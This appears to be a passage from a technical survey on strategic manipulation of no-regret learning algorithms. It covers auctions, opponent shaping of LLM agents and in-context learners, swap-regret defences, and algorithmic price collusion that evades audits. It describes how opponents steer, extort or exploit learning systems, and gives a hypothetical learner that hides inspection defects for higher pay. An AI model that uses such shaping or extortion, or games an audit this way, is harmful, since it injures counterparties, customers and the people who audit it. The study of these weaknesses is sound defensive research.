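- **The learner has only two actions.** It can then be improved in hindsight only by always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so low external regret already implies low swap regret. The inspector in the first section, who faced a learner with two actions, therefore cannot earn more than −1/4 per round in the long run.
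- **The two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant.** Anything the optimizer gains, the learner loses, so the learner's guarantee about its own payoff also limits the optimizer's.

### The totals as a position to be steered

The plan in the example is a special case of a general method. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's N payoff totals as the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space. They divide the space into regions, one for each of the learner's actions. In Left's region, Left has the highest total and the learner plays it.

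The optimizer moves the point. As long as it keeps to one mixed strategy, each total changes at a steady average rate, so the point moves in a straight line. The optimizer's payoff depends on its strategy and on the region the point is in. It therefore tries to find a path that keeps the point, for as much time as possible, where the learner's action is profitable for the optimizer.

With the totals in the order Left, Mid, Right, the path in the example starts at (0, 0, 0) and runs through Left's region to (50, −500, 0). It then turns, enters Right's region at (0, −450, 0) and ends on the border of Mid's region at (−450, 0, 0). The first leg yields no payoff, but it moves the point far enough from Mid's region that the last leg can be long.

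Three facts make the search for a good path easier. Only the differences between totals matter, so a game in which the learner has three actions needs only two dimensions. The optimizer can merge successive moves within one region into a single mixed strategy with the same average effect, so it only has to consider changing its strategy at the borders. It can also stretch a plan, earning twice as much if every leg is twice as long.

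Deng and colleagues prove that the best average payoff in this control problem is also what an optimizer with a plan fixed in advance can guarantee, to within any small margin, against every mean-based learner. They conjecture that an optimal path either needs at most N steps or repeats a cycle of at most N steps, but leave open how to compute it.

### A seller facing a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues found the same weakness earlier, in auctions. A seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for the item is drawn again each round. The buyer chooses its bids with a mean-based rule and keeps a separate record for each possible value.

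In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. A seller who sets one price for the whole game can earn at most 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve this maximum.

The seller can earn more by letting the buyer bid either 0, which gets nothing, or 1, which gets the item. For the first 600 rounds, the item is free to anyone who bids 1. After that, a bid of 1 costs 1. The buyer's three records develop as follows:

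- **Value 1/4.** Bidding 1 gains 1/4 each time while the item is free and then loses 3/4 each time. The surplus from the first 600 rounds lasts for another 200, so the buyer stops bidding 1 at about round 800.
- **Value 1/2.** Bidding 1 gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. The surplus lasts until the end, and the buyer bids 1 throughout.
- **Value 1.** Bidding 1 never loses money, so the buyer bids 1 throughout here too.

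The seller earns nothing in the first 600 rounds. It earns 200 in the next 200 rounds, when the buyer always pays 1, and another 200 in the last 400, when the buyer pays 1 half of the time. In total it earns 400, a third more than the best fixed price would bring in. The buyer has no external regret, although it paid 1 for items it valued at 1/4 or 1/2.

The seller can extract almost everything the item is worth to the buyer, here close to 600, by adding more possible bids and choosing separately when each one changes from free to expensive. The seller can specify this auction before the game starts, without knowing how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers bidding for the same item.

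Braverman and colleagues argue that even a sensible buyer could keep overpaying, because a buyer who doesn't know the seller's plan can't tell whether a run of high prices is temporary. Their result is more open to the objection that auctions in which people bid far above their value are unusual. In common formats where the winner pays its own bid, bidding above one's value never helps, so a buyer can rule it out from the start.

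This only partly protects the buyer. Suppose the winner pays its bid and the seller accepts bids of at least 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and at least 1/4 for the remaining 800. The buyer never bids above its value. When its value is 1/4, it pays 100 in total over the last 800 rounds. When its value is 1/2, it pays 50 in the first 400 rounds, then switches to 1/4 and pays another 50. When its value is 1, it keeps bidding 1/2 and pays 150, although switching would save it money. Bids of 1/2 gain it 1/2 each time from the start, whereas bids of 1/4 gain 3/4 each time only from round 401 on, so the lower bid's total gain does not catch up until round 1,200. The seller earns 350, still more than the 300 from a fixed price.

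Braverman and colleagues also describe a learning rule that removes this weakness. In the auction with free items, the buyer kept paying 1 for items worth 1/2 after round 800, although its record with items worth 1/4 had by then led it to stop buying those. Their rule adds a comparison with what the buyer would have done if its value had been lower. If the buyer also has no regret by this measure, the seller can earn no more in the long run than with the best fixed price.

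Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers on the search engine Bing behave in ways consistent with no-regret learning. They also note that search engines generally don't publish how they set minimum prices, and that anecdotal evidence suggests these prices change over time even for keywords with only one bidder. This doesn't establish that any search engine uses such a plan.

### What the optimizer has to know

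The plan of 500 rounds of Top and 500 of Bottom requires little knowledge of the learner's algorithm, because a plan of this kind works against every mean-based learner given enough rounds. The optimizer also doesn't have to watch what the learner does. Keeping the source code secret is therefore a weak defence if outsiders can guess that the system uses a standard rule. The optimizer must know the learner's payoffs, however, since they determine how the totals change.

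The best plan can be hard to find even with complete knowledge. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, study an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and faces a multiplicative-weights learner with a known learning rate. They prove that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in T can always find a plan within cT of the best total, for some small positive constant c. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

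Assos and colleagues derive this from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which someone must visit every city once and return home by a short route, and every distance is 1 or 2. Earlier work showed that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a route within about 0.18% of the shortest. Assos and colleagues turn each instance of this problem into a game in which the optimizer's actions are journeys between cities. A fast method for finding near-optimal plans in these games would therefore give a fast method for finding near-optimal routes.

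The result offers learners little protection. It concerns the hardest games, where the number of actions has to grow with T. It also rules out only near-optimal plans, and an opponent can do a lot of damage with a worse one. Assos and colleagues list settings with efficient methods, including auctions, contracts, games with two actions per player, and learners with a small memory.

An optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs must first find out how the learner responds, which can take very long against a mean-based learner. In the three-action game, the learner took 50 rounds to abandon Left after the optimizer switched to Bottom, and a longer first half would have delayed it further. If an optimizer tries one strategy after another, each trial may have to run long enough to outweigh the earlier ones in the learner's history. For some games and mean-based learners, the number of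 rounds needed to get close to the Stackelberg value grows exponentially with the number of the optimizer's actions. Against a learner with low swap regret, it grows only polynomially.

Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* whether predictions from a machine-learning model can shorten the search. One kind of advice is a simulator that predicts the learner's next move from the history of play. The optimizer can experiment on the simulator, then use what it finds against the real learner. A polynomial number of rounds, including those played against the simulator, is enough if the simulator has low regret and leads to a strategy worth nearly as much as the true Stackelberg strategy.

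The other kind of advice is a prediction of the learner's payoffs, which may be wrong. Ideally the optimizer would earn nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and still have no regret when it is bad. Handina and colleagues show that this is possible in games with two actions per player if the learner keeps its regret low over every long enough stretch of the game. The optimizer plays strategies slightly to either side of the recommended one and checks whether the learner's response changes between them. They prove that in larger games no method can give both guarantees against every no-regret learner. Checking the advice can also take as many rounds as finding a good strategy without it.

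All of this concerns reaching the Stackelberg value. Handina and colleagues do not show that imperfect advice would let an optimizer exceed that value, as the plan in the three-action game does. However, a good enough prediction of the payoffs would give the optimizer the information that such a plan requires.

### Opponent shaping

Many AI systems learn by small gradient steps like those in the first section, usually without a regret guarantee. Researchers working on "opponent shaping" study how another player can influence what these systems learn.

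The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does. Two naive learners, which treat each other as a fixed part of the environment, typically end up defecting all the time.

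Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method called LOLA that takes the other side's next learning step into account. Let θ1 and θ2 be the two players' parameters, and let V1 and V2 be their expected returns. A naive player 1 adjusts θ1 to increase V1(θ1, θ2). A LOLA player instead tries to increase

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 = η × (the gradient of V2 with respect to θ2).

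Here Δθ2 is the step that a naive player 2 would take next, and η is its step size. The step depends on θ1 because player 1's behaviour determines which changes would benefit player 2. For small steps, the quantity is approximately

V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 · (the gradient of V1 with respect to θ2).

The second term is large when player 2's learning changes its strategy in a way that helps player 1. For instance, if player 1 starts to answer defection with defection, player 2 has more to gain from learning to cooperate, which benefits player 1. A naive learner's update has no term for this effect.

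Foerster and colleagues measured the average reward per round when each method played against itself and against the other:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The LOLA player gets more than its naive opponent, but the opponent also does better than it would against another naive learner. Two LOLA players mostly learn tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Shaping can therefore help the learner being shaped, depending on the game and the shaper's objective.

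In its basic form, LOLA needs the opponent's parameters and assumes that the opponent is a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from observed play. In a game where two players collect coins of their own or the other's colour, pairs of LOLA players picked up their own colour about 80% of the time with direct access to the parameters and about 60% with estimates. *COLA* (2022) points out that the assumption of a naive opponent is wrong whenever the opponent is also shaping the LOLA player's learning, and that LOLA players then behave as if they could influence the opponent without having to adapt to its influence.

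In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) also criticize LOLA for looking only a few learning steps ahead. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole learning process as a larger game. In each move of this larger game, the shaper chooses a policy for an entire episode of the original game, and the opponent then updates its own policy. By playing the larger game many times, the shaper learns which sequence of policies earns the most over, say, 100 of the opponent's updates. It doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, although in the simplest experiments it could see the opponent's current policy.

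Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned a known strategy called zero-determinant extortion. The extortioner plays so that the opponent can raise its own reward only by raising the extortioner's by more. A learner that tries to increase its own reward then moves towards cooperation on unequal terms. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS received more reward than mutual cooperation would have given it against every opponent tested in this game.

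### Shaping language models and other sequence models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) describe *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* as the first study of opponent shaping between language-model agents. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, and each move was a single word or letter. The naive learner updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its play affected the other model's updates.

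They tested trained pairs in several games. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection pays 1.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating, then reduced its cooperation in stages while the other model kept cooperating. By the end, the shaper was defecting almost all the time. A naive learner given a summary of past play did not produce the same effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success.

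In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the shaper did better than any optimizer could in the long run against a no-regret learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner earned 0.10 per round against an opponent that nearly always defected, when constant defection would have earned it at least 1. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the naive learner lost 0.99 per round. The game's Stackelberg value is 0, so by the theorem of Deng and colleagues, a no-regret learner could not keep losing that much. An audit of external regret could therefore have caught both failures, unlike the one in the three-action game. Both failures show how exposed a learner can be when its update rule has no regret guarantee.

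Chicken is different because each player either swerves or goes straight, and both do very badly if neither swerves. The shaper nearly always went straight, so the naive learner did best by swerving and had almost no regret. An optimizer could get the same result from a no-regret learner by always going straight.

The same method also produced cooperation. In the stag hunt, where two players do best by jointly choosing a risky option, pairs of naive learners earned an average reward of 1.30 each, while pairs that included a shaper earned 3.96 each. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it preferred mutual cooperation, the naive learner's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86. They caution that they tested only one small model, in games with two actions per player and fixed words for moves. Agents that can talk to each other might be easier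 or harder to shape.

A system may be open to shaping even if its parameters stay fixed during use. Sequence models, including language models, can adapt to earlier events in the same interaction, which is called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models against many randomly chosen opponents in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The models learned to infer each opponent's type from its moves and switch to a best response within the game.

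Weis and colleagues then froze one of these models and trained a new one against it. The new model learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its tendency to adapt and taking the larger share of the reward. When they trained two extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative. Models trained against a mixture of learning and fixed opponents also cooperated, but models trained only against another learner, or told at the start whom they were facing, defected.

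The frozen model is the important case for an auditor because its parameters never changed during play, so a check for training would have found nothing wrong. Its state, in the first section's sense, was the record of the game so far, and its opponent chose half of the moves in that record. Weis and colleagues studied small networks in a single game, so their results don't establish how easily an opponent could extort a large language model in a realistic task.

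## Learning rules that an opponent cannot exploit by varying its play

The optimizer in the three-action game profited from a learner that had no external regret but a swap regret of 0.45 per round. A designer can prevent this by choosing a rule that keeps swap regret low. No other requirement on the rule alone gives stronger protection against an opponent that varies its play. In ordinary two-player games, an opponent facing a low-swap-regret learner can earn no more than roughly the Stackelberg value in the long run.

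### How a rule keeps swap regret low

The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour devised a standard method for building such a rule. As Hartline describes it, the rule runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. In every round, each copy outputs a probability for every action. The rule combines these outputs so that the probability of playing an action equals the probability of following that action's copy.

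Suppose copy A recommends A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while copy B recommends A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The rule then plays A with probability 2/3, because following copy A two thirds of the time and copy B one third of the time gives A a total probability of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

After the round, copy A receives two thirds of each action's payoff as feedback, and copy B receives one third. If copy A has low external regret on its share, the learner would have gained little by replacing A with any other action whenever it played A. The same is true of copy B, so the learner's swap regret is low.

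Separate records would have prevented the optimizer's plan in the three-action game from working, because the plan relied on Mid's large deficit from the first half. Under the new rule, the copy for Right has almost no history when the learner starts playing Right. Each round in which the optimizer plays Bottom adds 1 to Mid in that copy's record and nothing to Right, so the learner soon switches to Mid, where the optimizer loses 2 per round.

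The rule learns more slowly. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bounds after 10,000 rounds are about 0.02 per round for external regret and 0.04 for swap regret.

### Why the optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value

Suppose first that the learner has no swap regret at all. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Sort the rounds into groups according to the action the learner played.
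2. Within a group, work out how often the optimizer played each of its actions. These frequencies form a mixed strategy. Since the learner's action is the same throughout the group, both players earned on average what they would have earned if the optimizer had used that mixed strategy all along.
3. The learner could not have gained by replacing its action in this group, so the action is a best response to the mixed strategy. The optimizer could therefore have committed to that strategy and received the same response. No commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value, so the optimizer's average in the group is no higher than that.
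4. The optimizer's overall average is a weighted average of the groups, so it cannot exceed the Stackelberg value either.

Low external regret doesn't support the third step, because the learner's action may still be a poor response within a group.

A real learner has a little swap regret, so its action in each group is only nearly a best response. Hartline shows that the optimizer's average payoff is then at most the Stackelberg value plus C times the swap regret per round, where the constant C depends on the game's payoffs.

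In the three-action game, C is 2. In the rounds where the learner played Left, the optimizer played Bottom 1/11 of the time. Left is only just a best response to that mixture, and the optimizer earned 0 in those rounds. All of the optimizer's gain and all of the learner's swap regret, 0.45 per round, came from the rounds where the learner played Right. The optimizer earned exactly twice that regret, 0.9 per round.

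Against the Blum–Mansour rule, the optimizer could earn at most about 0.15 per round in a game of 10,000 rounds and 0.015 in a game of a million. (The learner's payoffs in this game range from −1 to 1, which doubles the regret bound.)

### Non-manipulability and the menu of outcomes

A learner is non-manipulable if an optimizer gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy instead of repeating its best fixed mixed strategy. This must hold whatever the optimizer's payoffs are, because the learner may not know them.

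A learner that always plays the same action is non-manipulable, but it can have enormous regret, so researchers ask which learners are both non-manipulable and no-regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) explains that in two-player games where each side chooses from a finite list of actions, these are exactly the learners with no swap regret.

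They use the idea of a "menu". The optimizer's plan in the three-action game produced the following outcome, where each cell gives the share of rounds in which a pair of actions occurred:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottom | 5% | 0% | 45% |

These shares are enough to calculate both players' average payoffs and regrets. The learner's menu is the set of all such tables that an optimizer can bring about in the long run, and mixtures of them. An optimizer that understands the learner picks the table with the highest average payoff for itself.

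In a best-response outcome, the optimizer uses one mixed strategy and the learner best responds to it. The menu of a no-swap-regret learner contains only these outcomes and mixtures of them. The table above is on the menu of a mean-based learner but not on that of a no-swap-regret learner. If a learner's menu contains a table that is neither a best-response outcome nor a mixture of them, some possible optimizer would gain more from that table than from any fixed strategy. That optimizer could manipulate the learner, though the learner's current opponent may not be able to.

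Avoiding manipulation can also increase the learner's reward. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that for every rule that can incur high swap regret, there is some optimizer against which the learner would earn strictly more with a no-swap-regret rule, though they don't claim that this holds against every optimizer.

### Protection can be slow to arrive

The constant C can be very large, in which case even a tiny swap regret leaves the optimizer a lot to gain. Hartline gives the following example, with the optimizer's payoff first and ε a small positive number:

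| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The optimizer earns a positive payoff only when it plays Up and the learner plays Left. But if the optimizer commits to playing Up with any positive probability, the learner prefers Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the learner has a swap regret of r per round. The optimizer can play Up with probability r/ε while the learner keeps playing Left, since Right would earn the learner only r more. With ε = 0.01, a swap regret of 0.001 lets the optimizer earn 0.1 per round. Here C is 1/ε, or 100.

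If the designer sets up the Blum–Mansour rule for payoffs of up to 1, Hartline's bound guarantees a swap regret of at most 0.001 only after about 5.5 million rounds. If the designer knew that the learner's payoffs never exceed 0.01 and adjusted the rule to match, about 550 rounds would be enough. The designer can't make this adjustment when the small payoffs are part of a game that also has large ones.

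Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that swap regret depends on the scale of the learner's payoffs, but the optimizer's possible gain does not. They therefore measure how far the outcome is from the no-swap-regret menu. A rule that directly reduces this distance would limit the optimizer's gain to 0.1 per round in Hartline's example after 1,600 rounds, however small ε is. To use such a rule, the learner must know its payoffs for every pair of actions and observe the opponent's moves.

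### Private information and sequences of moves

In a Bayesian game, players have private information, like the buyer in the last section who learns its value before each auction. In an extensive-form game such as poker, players make several moves in turn. A strategy in either kind of game is a plan for every situation the player could face, and it is no longer obvious what it means to swap one strategy for another.

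Suppose a buyer's value is either low or high, and the buyer bids aggressively half of the time at each value. It might be switching between "always bid aggressively" and "never bid aggressively", or between "bid aggressively only when the value is low" and "bid aggressively only when the value is high". Its behaviour at each value looks the same either way, but replacing one of the plans would have different effects.

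Researchers have proposed several definitions of swap regret for such games. The strictest treats every complete plan as a separate action. Keeping this regret low guarantees non-manipulability, but a game can have an enormous number of plans, and in some extensive-form games no rule can reduce this regret in a reasonable number of rounds. Weaker definitions allow efficient rules but do not guarantee non-manipulability.

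Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose "profile swap regret", which they calculate from the overall outcome. They split the outcome into parts, each with one fixed strategy for the optimizer and one for the learner. For each part, they calculate how much more the learner would have earned by best responding, then take the weighted average. Since there are many ways to split an outcome, they use the split that gives the lowest regret.

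If profile swap regret is zero, the outcome is a mixture of best-response outcomes, and the proof from the two-player case applies. They prove that low profile swap regret is necessary and sufficient for non-manipulability in these games. They also give an efficient rule whose total distance from the no-regret menu over T rounds grows only with the square root of T.

A log of past play is harder to check. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always calculate how far an outcome is from the set of outcomes with no profile swap regret, even in Bayesian games. So a designer can build a rule that provably stays close to this set, but an auditor with only the log may have no practical way to measure the distance. The regret in the pricing audit is easy to calculate because the audit considers only replacing one listed price with another.

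The efficient rule avoids this difficulty by starting with a larger but simpler set of demands on the learner's play, including some that no learner could meet. When it encounters an impossible demand, it removes that demand and others like it, then continues.

The guarantee also assumes that the learner can see the optimizer's strategies. A learner that sees only what each of its own strategies would have earned must meet a stricter condition, called polytope swap regret, to be non-manipulable in every such game.

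### Several learners facing one optimizer

An online marketplace may face many sellers who each use a learning algorithm. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) that such learners can be jointly manipulable even if each has no swap regret.

In their example, two learners and an optimizer each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer and 0 otherwise. The optimizer earns 1 if the two learners choose differently. Both learners use the same version of the Blum–Mansour rule and see the same history, so in each round they have the same probability p of choosing 1. But they draw their actions independently, so they disagree with probability

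2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².

The optimizer's payoff is therefore highest, at 1/2, when p is exactly 1/2. It can keep p close to 1/2 by alternating 0 and 1, because the counts of 0s and 1s then never differ by more than one. Over T rounds, this earns the optimizer at least 1/2 − 1/(8T) per round.

A fixed strategy does worse. If the optimizer favours one number, both learners come to choose it and stop disagreeing. A fair coin favours neither number, but chance still puts one ahead, typically by about 100 after 10,000 flips. With the learning rate in the example, such a lead moves p from 0.5 to about 0.62 or 0.38, and the learners then disagree only 47% of the time.

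| Optimizer's play | What the learners do | Optimizer's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Both learn to choose 1 | Close to 0 |
| A fair coin each round | p wanders away from 1/2 | About 0.485 |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | p stays very close to 1/2 | Close to 0.5 |

The advantage of varying play is small here. Collina and colleagues prove only that it is at least about 0.000012 per round in the long run, although for a fair coin it is closer to 0.015. Because the advantage doesn't shrink to zero as the game gets longer, the learners are jointly manipulable.

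The example also depends on a tie. Against a fair coin, each learner earns 1/2 whatever it does, so both would still be best responding if one chose 0 and the other chose 1. If they broke the tie that way, as the definition of the Stackelberg value assumes, the optimizer would earn 1 per round. With a single learner, the optimizer can usually break a tie by slightly changing its mixed strategy, but here any such change pushes both learners toward the same number. The optimizer therefore does better than fixed play can against these two rules, but no better than it could with a perfectly cooperative pair of learners.

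If the learners shared private random numbers, they could act as a single learner that chooses pairs of actions, and the two-player theory would apply again. But competing sellers may not trust one another, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

### A repair that requires Nash equilibria

Collina and colleagues construct rules that restore joint non-manipulability without shared random numbers. The rules aim for outcomes in which the learners are in a Nash equilibrium with one another, given some mixed strategy of the optimizer. Each learner's program keeps a record of the accumulated difference between the actual play and a series of such targets. In each round it does the following:

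1. It sets up a game between the learners and an imaginary opponent. The learners have their real payoffs, while the opponent's payoff is higher the more its action would add to the accumulated difference.
2. It computes a Nash equilibrium of this game. All the programs use the same method and the same way of breaking ties, so they find the same equilibrium.
3. It plays its own learner's part of the equilibrium and records the whole equilibrium as the target for the round.

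The imaginary opponent has already chosen the action that would add most to the difference, so the real optimizer cannot push it further in that direction than the target does. The accumulated difference therefore grows slowly, and after T rounds the average outcome is within √(2/T) of the target set, or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds.

This limits what the optimizer can achieve, but a fixed strategy might still achieve less than a varying one. Collina and colleagues therefore let the optimizer request any target outcome with a fixed strategy. In a game of a million rounds, the learners spend the first 10,000 playing fixed actions and counting how often the optimizer uses one particular action. That frequency identifies an entry in a public list of outcomes. The learners then play their parts of that entry for as long as the optimizer's behaviour remains consistent with it.

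In the matching game, the repair roughly doubles what the optimizer can earn. An optimizer that chooses its moves with a nearly fair coin can request the outcome in which one learner always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, which earns it close to 1 per round. The learners lose nothing, since each still matches about half the time. The repair makes them non-manipulable by raising what the optimizer earns from fixed play rather than by lowering what it earns from varied play.

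The learners don't need to know the optimizer's payoffs, but they must know one another's and follow the same procedure. Collina and colleagues add a test to detect when a learner stops cooperating. Each learner compares its own payoffs with what it would expect if the others were following the procedure. If the discrepancy is too large to be due to chance, the learner switches permanently to an ordinary no-swap-regret rule. It then keeps its own regret guarantee, but the guarantee of joint non-manipulability applies only when all the learners cooperate.

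Having to compute Nash equilibria is a serious obstacle because computer scientists believe no fast method can do this for all games. Collina and colleagues prove that a better design cannot avoid this obstacle in general. They have the two learners play an arbitrary two-player game, in which the optimizer's actions don't affect the learners' payoffs. The optimizer can either bet that a particular learner would do better by switching to a particular alternative, or decline to bet and earn 0. A bet pays the optimizer exactly what the learner would gain by switching.

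The optimizer can work out the learners' current probabilities from their rules, and it can choose a profitable bet whenever those probabilities don't form a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium, neither learner can gain by switching, so no bet has a positive expected payoff. Fixed betting earns nothing in the long run against no-regret learners, so jointly non-manipulable learners must keep the optimizer's average payoff close to 0. This means they must be near a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. Running the learners and picking a round at random would therefore give an approximate equilibrium of the original game at least half the time.

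A fast general-purpose rule of this kind would thus give a fast way to find Nash equilibria. This holds even if the learners are only required to have low external regret. The result applies to rules that must work in every game, so it doesn't rule out practical solutions for a few sellers with short price lists, where computing an equilibrium may be easy.

### Simpler rules for first-price auctions

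Designers can avoid much of this complexity in some auctions. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a single buyer in repeated first-price auctions, where the buyer pays its bid if it wins. The buyer's value for the item is drawn independently from the same distribution each time, and after each auction the buyer sees the lowest bid that would have won. The aim is low regret while keeping the seller's average revenue close to what the best fixed price would earn.

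The mean-based buyer in the last section kept a separate record for each possible value, and the seller exploited it. Cai and colleagues instead have the buyer update one strategy that covers all values, described by how often it makes each possible bid. They also credit the strategy with a straight-line approximation of its payoff, based on how the payoff would respond to small changes in the strategy, rather than with the payoff it earned. They call the resulting measure "linearized regret".

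The difference matters for a buyer that overpays. Suppose its value for the item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and it bids 0.5 whenever that value is at least 0.4. If the bid is just enough to win, the buyer wins 60% of the time, pays 0.30 per auction on average and makes an average profit of 0.12, which is better than never winning.

The linearized calculation counts every item the buyer wins as worth only 0.4, the lowest value at which the buyer wins. The credit is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.30 = −0.06, which pushes the buyer toward lower bids.

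This also limits the seller's revenue. A fixed price of 0.4 would sell 60% of the time and earn 0.24, no more than the best fixed price earns. The seller's actual revenue of 0.30 is this 0.24 minus the buyer's credit of −0.06. In general, the seller can beat the best fixed price only to the extent that the buyer's credit is negative. A buyer with low linearized regret against always bidding 0 cannot build up much negative credit, so the seller's average advantage disappears in the long run.

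Many standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, keep linearized regret low if they receive this feedback. The seller in the last section could exploit multiplicative weights, so an auditor who recognizes the algorithm still has to check what feedback it receives. Low ordinary regret does not rule out exploitation. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the buyer outperforms every fixed bidding strategy, but the seller still earns more per round than the best fixed price would bring in, by a constant amount.

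The new rules also have a smaller regret bound than an earlier method based on gradient ascent. With K possible positive bids, the bound grows with the square root of log K instead of the square root of K. For 100 bids, this makes it almost five times smaller, ignoring constant factors. A buyer that doesn't know how its values are distributed can estimate the distribution from past auctions. Cai and colleagues deliberately make this estimate slightly too low, because an estimate that was too high could allow the seller extra revenue.

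Cai and colleagues report that Zhao independently obtained a similar result for auctions with several bidders who know their value distributions. Collina and colleagues point out that the work on auctions relies on the structure of single-item auctions and assumes that the seller wants revenue. It gives no comparable guarantee against a seller with another aim, such as driving one bidder out of the market.

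### What fixed play can still achieve

Non-manipulability limits how much an opponent gains by varying its play, but its best fixed strategy may already be bad for the learner, as in the game of chicken from the last section.

An opponent's fixed play can also harm people outside the game, because regret depends only on the learner's payoffs. Suppose a client always pays a learning system 2 for an inspection report that hides a defect and 1 for a report that discloses it. A no-swap-regret learner will learn to hide nearly every defect because hiding defects earns it more.

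A stricter regret requirement would not help. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, in games where the learner has no weakly dominated actions, every outcome on the no-swap-regret menu is also on the menu of every no-regret learner. Any learner that reliably avoids one of these outcomes must therefore sometimes incur regret.

The same problem can arise in pricing. Hartline describes markets where one seller commits to a high price and its rivals' best responses are also prices above the competitive level. All the sellers then earn more at their customers' expense, and the rivals have no swap regret.

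## A pricing algorithm that passes its audit while prices stay high

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market with two sellers. One sets its prices with a no-regret or no-swap-regret rule, and the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution. Prices can stay near the monopoly level, even though the first seller would pass the pricing audit described earlier. The second seller never reacts to anything, so it cannot be punishing the first for low prices.

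### The pricing game

Both sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and one buyer arrives per round. The sellers choose their prices simultaneously from 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. The cheaper seller makes the sale, and they split it equally if their prices tie. The buyer always buys, so a monopolist would charge 1. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

In a Nash equilibrium of a single round, neither seller charges more than 2/k. At a shared price of 3/k, each seller earns 1.5/k but could earn 2/k by lowering its price one step. At a shared price of 2/k, a seller gains nothing by undercutting, because it earns 1/k either way. With k = 100 price levels, competitive prices are therefore 0.02 or less.

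The seller with the no-regret rule is the learner, and the seller with the fixed distribution is the optimizer. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a market that the learner enters first, after which the optimizer looks for a profitable response. The optimizer doesn't have to understand the learner, because a trial-and-error search over fixed price distributions would be enough.

### How a fixed distribution keeps prices high

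A single fixed price would fail, because the learner would undercut it by one step and take every sale. Suppose instead that the optimizer's price exceeds p with probability (1/e)/p, for every p from 1/e (about 0.37) up to 1. It charges exactly 1 in the remaining 37% of rounds. The learner then earns the same amount wherever it sets its price in this range:

| Learner's price | Chance that the optimizer charges more | Learner's average earnings |
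|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 0.37 |
| Just below 1 | 37% | 0.37 |

If the learner settled at the lowest of these prices, the optimizer would never sell anything. The optimizer can break the tie by moving a little probability from its own lowest prices to its highest. Moving 0.01 adds 0.005 to the learner's earnings at a price of 0.50 and nearly 0.01 to its earnings just below 1, so the top of the range becomes the learner's best response. This costs the optimizer about 0.004 per round. A smaller shift would cost less, but the learner would take longer to detect the difference.

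Once the learner charges just below 1, the optimizer undercuts it in 63% of rounds and sells at an average price of 0.58. The learner makes the sale in the other 37%, at a price of nearly 1. Each seller earns an average of about 1/e, or 0.37, per round, and buyers pay about 2/e, or 0.74.

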